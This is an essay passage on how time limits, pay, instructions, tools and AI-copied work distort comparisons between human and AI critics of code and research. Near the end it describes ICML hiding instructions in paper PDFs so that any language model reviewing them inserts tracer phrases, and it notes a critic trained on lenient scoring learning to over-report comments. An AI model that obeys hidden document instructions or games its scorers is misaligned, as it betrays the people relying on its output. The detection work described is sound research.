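Each problem had one solution that passed a set of automatic tests and one that failed. A model wrote a critique of each solution. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run any code.

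The experiment measured whether a critique helps somebody else reach the right decision, which is closer to what developers ultimately want from critiques than whether people or models write better ones. It does not show who writes better critiques, because only the model wrote any.

The time limit affected which problems the researchers could use. They needed pairs of working and failing solutions that people would find hard to tell apart. Fairly easy problems would have been enough with a very short limit, but the researchers wanted a reasonable one, so they needed harder problems. ChatGPT rarely solved those, so they had to generate many attempts to get a working solution. The critic, an early version without the search procedure, had only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs in the failing solutions.

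McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance explains the result. If they are right, giving the contractors an hour instead of 20 minutes would not have made the critiques more useful, although the contractors might have done better on their own.

The limit could still have mattered if the critiques had been better. If each of the two critiques makes four claims and a contractor needs three minutes to check each claim, checking them all takes 24 minutes, and the contractor runs out of time. A short limit can therefore make a good critique look useless, especially if the critique is long. The ban on running code makes this worse, because a person may need a long time to work out by reading what a single test run would show.

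### When the winner changes with the time budget

The best evidence that the time allowed can change whether humans or models do better comes from AI research tasks, which involve much more than critique. In 2024, METR introduced RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems. AI agents, which are models that can run code and use other tools, did better than human experts when both had little time, but the experts overtook them when both had longer.

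*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern over a longer period. AI agents and people with doctoral training in machine learning tried to reproduce the results of recent research papers from scratch. OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after one hour. The humans started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours. On three of the papers, the humans scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1.

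In the formula's terms, o1 searched quickly but had a low ceiling, much like the fast novice. Raising its time limit from 12 hours to 36 increased its average score across all 20 papers only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

Several choices made the human baseline stronger. Three people attempted each paper, and after a week only the best of the three continued. People worked part-time over up to four weeks, so they could rest and think between sessions. They could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants, so the result compares o1 with people who may have had AI help.

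The hours were not quite equivalent either, because the researchers counted a night as working time if a participant's computer was running an experiment. Forty-eight recorded hours could therefore include much less than 48 hours of human effort.

The difference between time allowed and time spent mattered for the models too. In the first version of the test, most models often stopped long before the 12-hour limit, treating either the job as finished or a problem as unsolvable. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop early and told the models to work in small steps. The average score of o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%.

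Some newer models also gain a lot from extra time. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write training tasks of the right difficulty for another model. Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180. It needed the extra time to try its drafts on the other model and adjust them, because it could not work out their difficulty by reasoning alone. A critic that can run a program may benefit similarly. The illustration above, which holds the model at 60% while the people improve, would then be unfair to the model.

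Experts with enough time don't always beat models, even though RE-Bench and PaperBench might suggest that they do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models and experts design experiments and draw conclusions from them on eight open-ended research tasks. The baseline was the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 could match it with less than half the computing power for experiments (the estimated ratio was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

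For its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also had to add tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). That task resembles critique more than coding does, because it requires judging somebody else's reasoning and has no automatic check. But it produces a score rather than a list of flaws, so the result is only indirect evidence about critiques.

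### Fatigue

People get tired, so two hours without a break may be worth less than two separate hours. Common advice on code review is to stop after about an hour. In the illustration, suppose the expert's search speed starts at 0.02 but falls steadily, halving about every 69 minutes. The share found after *t* minutes becomes

*0.8 × (1 − e^(−2(1 − e^(−0.01t))))*

After two hours, the tired expert has found 60% of the flaws instead of 73%. Without a break, the expert never finds more than 69%, despite being able to recognise 80%.

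Fatigue can look like missing knowledge, because the reviewer's score stops rising in both cases. A break can help tell them apart. If the reviewer comes back the next morning and soon finds several more flaws, the reviewer was tired. If the reviewer is rested and finds nothing in another hour, they probably can't recognise the flaws that are left.

The eye-tracking experiment gives slight evidence that fatigue isn't a serious problem in short sessions. Participants reviewed the four files in different orders in a session of about an hour, and Khojah and colleagues found no credible effect of order on how long people looked at the code. That doesn't rule out fatigue, since a tired person may look at a line for just as long and take in less of it. The study also has little bearing on contractors who may review code all day.

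### Equal minutes, equal cost or neither

Giving the human and the model the same number of minutes constrains them differently. A model can read a 77-line program and write a critique in seconds, and a developer can shorten the wait for 28 drafts by generating many of them at once. Faster computers would also change a model's score under a fixed time limit, even if the model stayed the same.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Outside that range, longer tasks were generally harder. Nobody seems to have done the same analysis for finding flaws. But if the same pattern holds, a bug that takes a person half an hour to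 find may be no harder for a model than one that takes three minutes. A ten-minute limit would then remove many more bugs from the human's score than from the model's.

Giving human and model critics equal time makes sense when the critique is needed by a deadline. If a company must approve a security fix within 15 minutes, it needs to know what each critic can find in 15 minutes.

When money is the limit, equal cost is the better rule. Suppose a programmer costs $60 an hour and a model's critique costs $0.50. Fifty minutes of the programmer's time then costs as much as 100 critiques. Those 100 critiques aren't necessarily 100 times as useful as one, because models tend to repeat themselves and every new false complaint takes time to check. If each critique adds one new false complaint that takes the reader ten minutes to dismiss, checking them all takes almost 17 hours. A fair cost comparison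 has to include the reader's time, or the cost of a system that picks out the best comments.

Results at equal cost also go out of date quickly, since a model can go from losing to winning just because its price falls. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper cost $400, or about $33 an hour, which was not obviously cheaper than hiring a doctoral student. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests the following year, a run of Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

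A study can also fix the result and compare how long people take to reach it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a trial in which people worked on the same programming problem with one of two AI models. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that users of the older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. A study of critiques could similarly measure how long a person needs to find as many flaws as the model does. In the illustration, the expert needs 69 minutes, and the novices never find that many. This comparison is more informative than a single score at 50 minutes, when all three are behind the model.

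There is no reason to give the reviewers and the model equal time if the claim is about what people are able to notice. The reviewers should have as long as they can use, with breaks, until they stop finding anything new, and the model should have as many attempts as it can use. This test doesn't show which critic a company should pay for, but it comes much closer than a test with equal time to comparing what the human and the model can do.

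## How do pay and instructions change what people write?

The way researchers pay and instruct their human critics affects the baseline. A reviewer who is paid a flat fee has a reason to stop before the two hours allowed for a program are up, and one who is paid per comment has a reason to report problems they aren't sure are real.

### What each payment scheme rewards

A flat fee per program rewards the shortest review that the client will accept. For example, a contractor paid $25 per program would earn $60 an hour by finishing in 25 minutes, but only $30 an hour by taking 50. If another program is waiting, the extra 25 minutes of care would cost the contractor $25 in lost income.

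Reviewers paid by the hour don't lose money by spending another half hour on the same program instead of starting the next one. But they don't earn more for finding problems, so a slow reviewer earns as much as a thorough one. The quality of their reviews then depends heavily on whether anybody checks them. OpenAI paid its labelers by the hour in 2022 and checked their work occasionally.

A bonus for each valid flaw encourages reviewers to find more flaws, but it favours easy ones. If every flaw earns $5, a bug that takes five minutes to find pays $60 an hour, while one that takes an hour pays $5 an hour. Reviewers can also earn more by splitting one bug into three comments. A penalty for each false comment discourages guessing, but it can also discourage unusual points that a judge might reject.

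A prize for the best critique rewards beating the other entrants. In *Unjournal wants you to do an evaluation*, The Unjournal, a nonprofit that pays experts to evaluate research publicly, promised $500 for the most valuable independent evaluation, to be awarded once at least eight good ones had arrived. With eight equally good entries, each has a one-in-eight chance, worth $62.50 on average. If five extra hours of work doubled one entrant's chance, those hours would be worth another $62.50, or $12.50 an hour. Entrants who expect to lose have even less reason to work hard, and those who expect to win have a reason to write what they think the judges like.

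### When a doubtful comment is worth reporting

Bonuses and penalties also affect how sure a reviewer needs to be before reporting a problem. Suppose a valid comment earns a bonus *b* and a false one costs a penalty *c*. A reviewer who thinks a comment has probability *p* of being valid can expect to gain

*pb − (1 − p)c*

by reporting it. This is positive when

*p > c / (b + c)*

With a bonus of $5 and no penalty, the threshold is 0, so every suspicion is worth reporting. A $5 penalty raises the threshold to 0.5, and a $15 penalty to 0.75.

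Suppose a program has ten flaws and a reviewer has noticed 20 possible problems. The reviewer is 80% sure of five, 60% sure of another five and 20% sure of the other ten. If those estimates are accurate and no two of the problems are the same flaw, the three groups contain four, three and two real flaws respectively.

| Penalty for a false comment | Comments reported | Real flaws among them | Recall | Precision |
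|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 9 | 90% | 45% |
| $5 | 10 | 7 | 70% | 70% |
| $15 | 5 | 4 | 40% | 80% |

With the $5 penalty, this reviewer has higher recall and precision than a model with 60% recall and 60% precision. With no penalty, the model is more precise, and with the $15 penalty it finds more flaws. Researchers could therefore report that the model catches more flaws than the human just by raising the penalty, even though the reviewer noticed the same 20 things each time.

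Writing a comment also takes time. If it takes three minutes and the reviewer values their time at $30 an hour, each comment costs them $1.50. Even with no penalty, the threshold is then $1.50 / $5 = 0.3, so the reviewer leaves out the ten doubtful comments. Under a flat fee there is no bonus, so the reviewer has no financial reason to add comments once the review is good enough to be accepted.

Strictly speaking, *p* is the probability that the judge will accept the comment. Suppose an expert is 95% sure of a bug in an obscure library but thinks the contractor judging the comment has only a 60% chance of recognising the bug as real. With the $15 penalty, the expert would earn more on average by leaving the comment out. Heavy penalties combined with inexpert judges can therefore lead experts to withhold the comments they were hired to provide.

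A sensible penalty depends on what false alarms cost the reader. With the earlier figures for code review (60 minutes saved by a correct comment, 10 spent checking any comment and 20 more lost to a false alarm), a comment is worth sending if

*60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) > 0*

or when *p* is above 0.375. A bonus of $5 with a penalty of $3 gives reviewers the same threshold.

### Instructions and marking schemes

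Instructions can move the threshold without any change in pay. "List every problem you can find" implies that missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm, and "report only what you are sure of" implies the opposite. A reviewer who wants more work from the client has a good reason to comply. The person in the table might submit all 20 comments under the first instruction and five under the second. Saunders and colleagues gave the first kind of instruction when they asked their labelers for as many different critiques as possible.

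The instruction to "avoid petty points" works differently, because a petty point can be correct. Reviewers who follow it leave out small flaws even when they are certain of them, which lowers their recall if the list of known flaws includes those flaws.

Instructions may also ask people to edit a model's critique instead of writing their own. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the critique benchmark *CRITICEVAL* this way. GPT-4-turbo wrote the drafts, and human annotators reviewed and revised them. The revised critiques served as references with a fixed score of 8 out of 10, and GPT-4-turbo's own critiques of single answers scored 7.84. Because the references began as the model's own work, the close scores don't show that it almost matched people. Pay could make the problem worse. An annotator on a flat fee earns the most per hour by approving the draft unchanged, and even a conscientious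 one may not look for flaws the draft doesn't mention.

Training a model on judges' ratings in effect teaches it how they score. Suppose the judges add one point for each real flaw and subtract only a tenth of a point for each false comment. By the formula above, any comment with more than a 9% chance of being real is worth reporting. A critic who has learned this submits all 20 comments from the example and scores 9 − 1.1 = 7.9. A person who assumes that a false comment loses as much as a real one gains submits only ten and scores 7 − 0.3 = 6.7. Both noticed the same problems, and the first critic scores higher only because it knows how small the penalty for false comments is.

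CriticGPT had the advantage of adjusting its critiques to a long series of scores. The human critics came from the same pool as the judges, so they probably had some idea of what judges wanted, but they didn't have that training. Researchers could narrow the gap by giving people scored examples and feedback on a few practice critiques.

### Experiments on pay and performance

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants earned for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Pay helped mainly when it made people try harder and trying harder improved the result, as in memory tasks and dull clerical work. They argue that performance also depends on "cognitive capital", the skills and methods a person brings to the task, and that people acquire this over days or years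 rather than during an experiment.

A study by Libby and Lipe used a task close to critique. Participants studied 28 checks that an accountant might look for when auditing a company. Some received a flat $2. Others received 10 cents for each check they remembered correctly, and the top five also won $5 each. Those paid for performance worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 checks, compared with 9.8 for those on flat pay. But when participants only had to recognise the checks on a new list, pay made little difference (16.3 against 15.8).

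Writing a critique resembles the recall task, because critics have no list of possible bugs to choose from. Scoring a critique is closer to the recognition task if the judge has read a description of the bug. If the comparison holds, weak incentives would lower the quality of the critiques more than the quality of the scores.

Another experiment in the review, by Awasthi and Pratt, suggests that pay helps far more when people already have a useful skill. Participants who earned $2.42 for each correct answer to a judgement problem made errors 41% of the time, compared with 46% without the bonus. Among people who scored high on a test of perceptual differentiation (roughly, picking out a pattern from its surroundings), the error rate was 21% with the bonus and 44% without it.

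Extra pay can also make people perform worse. In a study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants predicted which students had won honours, with the help of a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Those without a bonus mostly followed the formula and got 66% right, while those who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63%. Extra pay might similarly lead a reviewer to do worse by trying to improve on a good checklist.

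Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 studies and found that introducing a little performance pay was more likely to change results than raising it from a little to a lot. They counted a flat fee for taking part as no performance pay. On that evidence, doubling a contractor's hourly wage may achieve less than adding a small bonus for each valid flaw the contractor finds. They warn that they did not choose the studies systematically.

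Later evidence suggests that pay has less effect. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* summarises a 2022 analysis of economics experiments by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, who found that negative and insignificant results had been under-reported. After they corrected for this, the average effect of financial incentives was negligible. The outcomes ranged from school grades to blood donations, so the average is a poor guide to how pay affects bug-finding. But the effect was also negligible in every setting they examined separately except laboratory experiments, where it was still tiny.

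### What happened when journals paid reviewers

Peer reviewers write critiques for real authors and editors, usually without pay, so trials that pay them are more relevant than most laboratory experiments. These trials measure several outcomes that are easy to confuse: whether people accept the invitation, whether they finish, how long they take and how good the review is.

*Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports a trial at *Critical Care Medicine* from September 2023 to March 2024. The journal sent 715 review invitations, offering $250 in alternating two-week periods and no payment in the others.

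The other main evidence comes from *Biology Open*, which pays £220 for a review that arrives within four working days and meets the editors' standard. After a small pilot in 2024, the journal extended the scheme to most submissions. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports the 2025 results.

| | *Critical Care Medicine*, unpaid | *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | *Biology Open*, unpaid | *Biology Open*, £220 |
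|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
| Accepted reviews completed | 88% | 94% | 87% | 98% |
| Time | 12 days per review (median) | 11 days per review (median) | 37.7 working days to first decision (mean) | 5.5 working days to first decision (mean) |
| Quality, as rated by editors | 75 out of 100 (median) | 75 out of 100 (median) | – | Fewer low scores than unpaid |

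In a trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, paying reviewers had no effect on the quality of reviews and modest effects on everything else, though the difference in acceptances could be due to chance. The main result was that the share of invitations that led to a finished review rose from 42% to 50%. An earlier trial at an economics journal, which Cotton and colleagues cite, found that a $100 gift card shortened the median review time by eight days.

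The unchanged quality score is weak evidence on whether better incentives would improve reviews, because the payment didn't depend on quality. According to the published article, *Effect of monetary incentives on peer review acceptance*, reviewers received a flat $250 check for fulfilling the invitation, which gave them a reason to finish a review but no financial reason to look for more flaws.

*Biology Open* makes payment depend on quality. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes how the pilot graded reviews. A helpful review scored 100, a weaker one scored 50 and brought the reviewer advice on how to improve, and a score of 0 meant no payment and no further invitations. Every review in the pilot scored 100, which is encouraging for the journal but can't show whether paid reviews were better than good unpaid ones. The scheme also pays nothing extra for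 finding another flaw once a review is clearly helpful.

We can't credit the large gains in speed and acceptance to the money alone. The journal recruits its paid reviewers in advance, and they know about the deadline when they sign up. The editor-in-chief, Daniel Gorelick, told Wilson (2026) in *ECR Asks* that the journal accepts only people at least five years past their doctorate, because more experienced scientists give it better reviews. *Fast & Fair peer review* reports that a fee per review worked better than a retainer in the pilot, which covered only 20 manuscripts.

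In his editorial *Biology Open 2025*, Gorelick (2026) argues that unpaid reviewers have little incentive beyond their own conscience to do their best work. He believes that quality has risen since the journal began paying reviewers, though he says the journal hasn't yet done the statistics. He also cites an acceptance rate that stayed between 33% and 35% as proof that rigour did not suffer. This is weak evidence, since a journal can accept the same share of papers whether its reviewers catch most of the errors or few of them. The peer-review newsletter Scalene (2026) described the latest evidence as showing that payment seems to improve quality as well as speed. The title of the preprint on the expanded scheme claims only that quality did not fall.

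Neither journal counted the flaws that reviewers missed. A trial with inserted errors, like the one at the *BMJ*, could count them, and would show much more about how pay affects a human baseline than an editor's overall rating does.

### The Unjournal's paid experts

The Unjournal pays experts for their critiques, which allows a direct comparison between a model and paid reviewers. According to its *For prospective evaluators*, first-time evaluators without a record of public reviewing earn $100, plus $100 for being prompt. Experienced evaluators earn $200 to $300 plus the same bonus, and the most useful evaluations win prizes. The organisation aimed for an average of $450 including prizes, but lowered the target to $350 in August 2025 because it lacked funds.

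Half of a newcomer's basic pay therefore depends on finishing on time. The prizes reward quality, but good work may not win one. Reputation may matter more, because the evaluations are public and evaluators can choose to sign them. Readers can at least look up these terms to see what reason evaluators had to work hard. The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes this kind of information under how developers elicited human performance.

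Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*, compared these experts with GPT-5 Pro on 45 papers in economics and social science. The model received the same rating criteria in a single prompt. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. For overall quality, the correlation between pairs of experts was 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's correlation with the experts' average was 0.52, or 0.44 after adjusting for an average being less erratic than one person's rating. These figures are imprecise because there were so few papers, but the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another. Its ratings were also higher than theirs, by an average of 6.4 points out of 100.

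There is less evidence on critiques than on ratings. For 14 papers, the researchers compared the problems GPT-5.2 Pro listed with summaries of the experts' main concerns written by The Unjournal's managers. On some papers the model raised nearly all of these concerns, and on others it missed important ones. GPT-5.2 Pro itself judged which points matched, and the researchers had not finished checking its judgments by hand.

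The experts' concerns again served as the answer key, so the model could not outscore the experts. *Results*, a supplement to the study, explains that a model's point could count as unmatched even if one of the experts had made it, because the managers summarized only the concerns they considered most important. Paying experts well made the answer key more credible, but the study did not vary their pay, so it does not show what they would have written for half the money or for a bonus per flaw.

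### Effort or knowledge?

None of the main comparisons between human and model critiques varied what the human critics earned. That includes OpenAI's two studies, the study of *Nature*-family papers and The Unjournal's. We can only infer whether better pay would have changed their results.

The CriticGPT contractors wrote short reviews, which McAleese and colleagues considered the main reason for their lower scores. Those short reviews are also most of the evidence for blaming weak incentives. People write short reviews when another comment earns them nothing, and Libby and Lipe's participants produced more items when they were paid for each one. If weak incentives were the problem, paying the contractors a few dollars per valid bug might have removed much of CriticGPT's lead.

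However, some of the contractors didn't know the relevant libraries, and a bonus wouldn't have given them that knowledge. It might also have led them to write more false comments. Review quality didn't change when *Critical Care Medicine* paid its reviewers, but this is only weak evidence that a bonus wouldn't have helped, because the journal paid for completed reviews regardless of quality.

Both explanations could be correct for different bugs. A bonus would help if a contractor had seen a bug and not bothered to write it up, but not if they didn't recognise it. Pay also affects who takes the job. A higher fee can attract a specialist who already has the relevant knowledge, though it may not give the same contractor more of it. Wilson remarked that £220 was a lot of money to her but wouldn't be to her professor, and Gorelick replied that a Nobel Prize winner would charge more.

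An experiment could separate these effects by having contractors and specialists review the same programs, with half of each group on a flat fee and half earning $5 for each valid bug and losing $3 for each false one. Total pay should be about equal under the two schemes, so that they differ in what they reward and not in how much they pay. If the contractors on the bonus scheme caught up with the model without losing precision, the original gap was mostly due to a lack of effort. If only the specialists improved, the contractors lacked knowledge, and no bonus would have made them a strong baseline.

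## Did the humans and the model have the same tools and information?

A reviewer who doesn't know a library can look it up if the researchers allow it. Researchers differ in what they allow, and people and models in the same study often work with different tools. In the CriticGPT study, the people had better tools than the model. The AI reviewers of *Nature*-family papers had tools that many human reviewers don't use.

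### Who could use what

CriticGPT worked only from the text of a question and an answer, while the contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues could run the program and consult manuals. Running code helps find many bugs. For example, a contractor who doubted the check for the folder /safedir could put a file in /safedir_old and see whether the program opened it.

The contractors had the advantage in tools but still found fewer of the inserted bugs, which makes CriticGPT's result more impressive. Their advantage may have been small, though. Language models are trained on text that includes programming manuals, so looking things up partly gave the contractors information the model already had. Reviewers of a large project can also search its other files, but these short programs had none.

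Kim and colleagues gave each AI reviewer a command line, a web search tool and the paper's files, which included source code for 74% of the papers. They told the reviewers to try running the code, install any missing software and write extra tests where useful. One AI reviewer claimed that a program for molecular simulation could fail when the shapes it had simulated became too similar, and ran a small test that produced the error.

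The journals' human reviewers worked as they normally do, and nobody controlled what they used. Some may have had the code but left it unopened because checking code takes so long. In those cases, the AI reviewers' advantage came from their instructions and the low cost of their time, not from better access.

The AI reviewers could also find and cite research that didn't exist when the human reviewers wrote. The papers appeared between January 2020 and October 2025, while the AI reviews date from around December 2025. Nine of the scientists' comments mention this as a weakness of the AI reviews.

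The researchers blocked the sites of *Nature*, Springer and the preprint server Research Square to keep the AI reviewers from finding the published papers or their reviews. The block couldn't remove what the models had learned in training, which might include some of the older papers and their reviews. It also hid many other articles that human reviewers could read.

Human reviewers knew some things that were not in any of the files. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details outsiders would need to reproduce the result. The scientist who rated this comment explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the work, keeps such material internal and that nobody expects authors to share it.

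The AI reviewers also overlooked information they did have. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. The scientists made 37 comments about such mistakes. Kim and colleagues attribute them to the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. When an agent had read too much, it replaced the earlier material with a summary and lost details. On balance, the tools probably favoured the AI reviewers, especially on papers with a lot of code, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

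SAFE, the fact-checking system that did better than crowdworkers, could search Google for every fact. The abstract of *Long-form factuality in large language models* doesn't specify which sources the crowdworkers could consult, and this affects what the result means. Suppose an answer says that a minor politician once taught chemistry, and only a local newspaper mentions this. SAFE can find the article. A crowdworker who has only an encyclopedia will mark the fact as unsupported, which is correct for that source but looks like a mistake to anyone who rechecks it on the open web. The comparison was fair in this respect only if the crowdworkers could search as freely as SAFE. Otherwise, part of SAFE's lead came from its access to Google.

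### Equal tools or normal tools

Researchers can make a comparison fair by giving both sides the same tools, or by giving each side the tools it would normally have at work. The first approach isolates skill, because a difference in tools can't explain the result. An employer can use the second to learn what each critic would deliver on the job.

The two can give different results. Suppose a reviewer always runs a program before criticising it, and the reviewer and a model find the following shares of bugs.

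| | Reading only | Reading and running |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 40% | 70% |
| Model | 60% | 65% |

If the researchers forbid both sides to run the program, the model wins by 20 points. If they allow both to run it, the human reviewer wins by 5. Access is equal in both tests, so requiring equal access doesn't settle which test to use. The ban lowers the reviewer's score by 30 points and the model's by only 5. Part of the reviewer's skill is choosing an input that will make the program fail, and the ban prevents the reviewer from using that skill.

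An employer would have little use for the reading-only result, since this reviewer never works that way. If the employer plans to show the model only the text of each program, the relevant comparison is 70% against 60%. The reading-only test would be useful for code that nobody can safely run, such as suspected malware.

Comparing the model with reviewers who have only their normal tools can also mislead. Suppose another company has never set up a safe place to run code, so its reviewers find 40% of the bugs, while a supplier's model, which has its own command line, finds 65%. The model would be an improvement, but the company could do better still by giving its reviewers a command line, and the comparison wouldn't show that.

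### Doctors without their books

A study of medical diagnosis provoked a dispute over whether the doctors and the model had the same tools and information. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested a Microsoft system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a few sentences about a patient. The doctor or the system then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with the full case file supplied the findings.

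Twenty-one doctors with a median of 12 years' experience attempted cases from the 56 most recent. On average they diagnosed 19.9% correctly, and the best doctor diagnosed 41%. Microsoft's system reached 85.5% in its most accurate configuration.

The researchers told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. This was reasonable because the original cases are online and a search could have turned up the answers. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, and search engines now show AI-written summaries. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the conditions were artificial, since the doctors lacked textbooks and other resources they would have in practice. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that doctors normally consult textbooks and colleagues, and that all the participants were generalists, who might refer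 such cases to a specialist.

During a case, the doctors and Microsoft's system could both ask questions, order tests and give a diagnosis. But a language model has learned much of what is in medical textbooks, while a doctor may rely on looking up rare diseases. The system also simulated a panel of five doctors who debated each case, but the real doctors had to work alone.

Textbooks probably wouldn't have closed a gap of more than 60 points, but the study can't show how much they would have helped. The researchers could have hidden the answers without banning all reference material, for example by giving the doctors an offline medical library.

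### When a model wrote the "human" critique

A human critic with a web browser can paste a program into a chatbot and submit the result, in which case the study is partly comparing the model with itself.

Suppose people find 40% of flaws, the model finds 60%, and 30% of the "human" critiques are copies of that model's work. The measured human baseline is

*0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46%*

and the model's lead shrinks from 20 points to 14. In general, if a share *q* of the critiques are copies, the measured lead is (1 − *q*) times the true one. Preference rates shrink towards 50% in the same way. If judges prefer the model's critiques to genuine human ones 80% of the time and treat copies as ties, the measured rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%.

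Researchers who know the share can correct for it by dividing the 14 points by 0.7. They seldom know it precisely, though, and if it could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, the true lead could be anywhere from 17.5 to 23.3 points.

The copies may also come from a different model. A newer model that finds 80% of flaws would raise the human baseline to 52%. An older one that finds 30% would lower it to 37%, increasing the tested model's lead to 23 points.

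Copying does more damage when the baseline is the best of several people. If three critics each copy 30% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them has copied in

*1 − 0.7³ = 66%*

of cases, and the copied critique will often be the one that scores best.

The CriticGPT contractors probably wrote most of their critiques themselves. Critiques pasted from ChatGPT would have included the bugs it invented, and the contractors' critiques had far fewer invented bugs than ChatGPT's.

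### How common is it?

Crowdworkers were using ChatGPT within months of its release. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, and estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which gives it some support.

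In 2023, summarising an abstract was easier to hand to a chatbot than most tasks. Chatbots have since become good at writing critiques too, and peer reviewers have started using them. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and applied it to later ones.

| Reviews classified as AI-generated | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
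|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.3% | 20.0% |
| *Nature Communications* | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 12.3% |

The detector was trained on the output of a single model, so it may miss reviews written by other models. Shen and Wang also expect it to miss reviews in which people wrote the main points and AI polished them. They cite a survey of 1,600 academics in which more than half said they had used AI tools while reviewing.

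These figures are relevant to the human baseline in Kim and colleagues' study because most of the papers it uses come from *Nature Communications*. Reviews of the older papers probably contain no AI text, but some reviews of the recent ones may. Even if 12% of the human reviews were copies of the tested model's work, a true 20-point lead would shrink only to 17.6 points.

The low overlap between human reviewers in that study doesn't rule out copying. If 12% of reviews were AI-written, only about 4% of papers with three reviewers would have two or more AI-written reviews that could overlap.

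### Bans, detectors and supervision

Asking people not to use AI has a modest effect. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, randomly assigned 720 workers on the platform Prolific to different versions of the summary task. The estimated share of AI use was 27.6% with no restrictions, 24.0% when workers were directly asked not to use AI, and 15.9% when they were also shown the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy as text. Chatbots can now read images, so showing the abstract as an image would reduce AI use much less today.

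Asking people afterwards doesn't work well either. The researchers found strong evidence that 31 workers had used ChatGPT, such as leftover fragments of its web page in the text they submitted. Only 11 of them admitted using it.

A ban may make the human work worse. Among the summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those by workers who had received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The request may have made people less careful, or the classifier may have missed some good AI-written summaries in the other groups. In the second case, the lower score is the more accurate human baseline.

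Experts also break rules against using AI. In 2026, ICML's *LLM Policy* set up two tracks for the machine-learning conference's reviewers, one that banned AI use and one that allowed some help, such as polishing a review. The organisers put reviewers on the stricter track only if they had chosen it or said that either was fine. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 of these reviewers used AI anyway, in 795 reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

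The organisers caught them by hiding an instruction in each paper's PDF for any language model reading it to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would be very unlikely to use both by chance, and false accusations should be rare.

Missed cases are much more likely. Reviewers could remove the instruction or edit the phrases out, and the method was publicly known for almost all of the review period. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews from the track that allowed AI, so the rate among reviewers who had promised not to use it was higher.

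Using hidden prompts to catch AI-written peer reviews is controversial. A critic quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) calls it a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Researchers who study critiques have the narrower aim of keeping AI text out of the human baseline, and hidden prompts could help with that. They would be harder to use with code, where a reader might notice a strange instruction in the file.

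An imperfect detector can still improve a baseline. In the example where 30% of critiques are copies, suppose a detector catches 80% of the copies and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine critiques. Of 100 critiques, the researchers discard 24 copies and about 3.5 genuine ones. Six copies remain among 72.5 critiques, and the measured baseline falls from 46% to 41.7%, close to the true 40%. This assumes that the wrongly flagged critiques are typical. If the detector tends to flag the most polished human writing, the researchers will discard work from some of their best critics.

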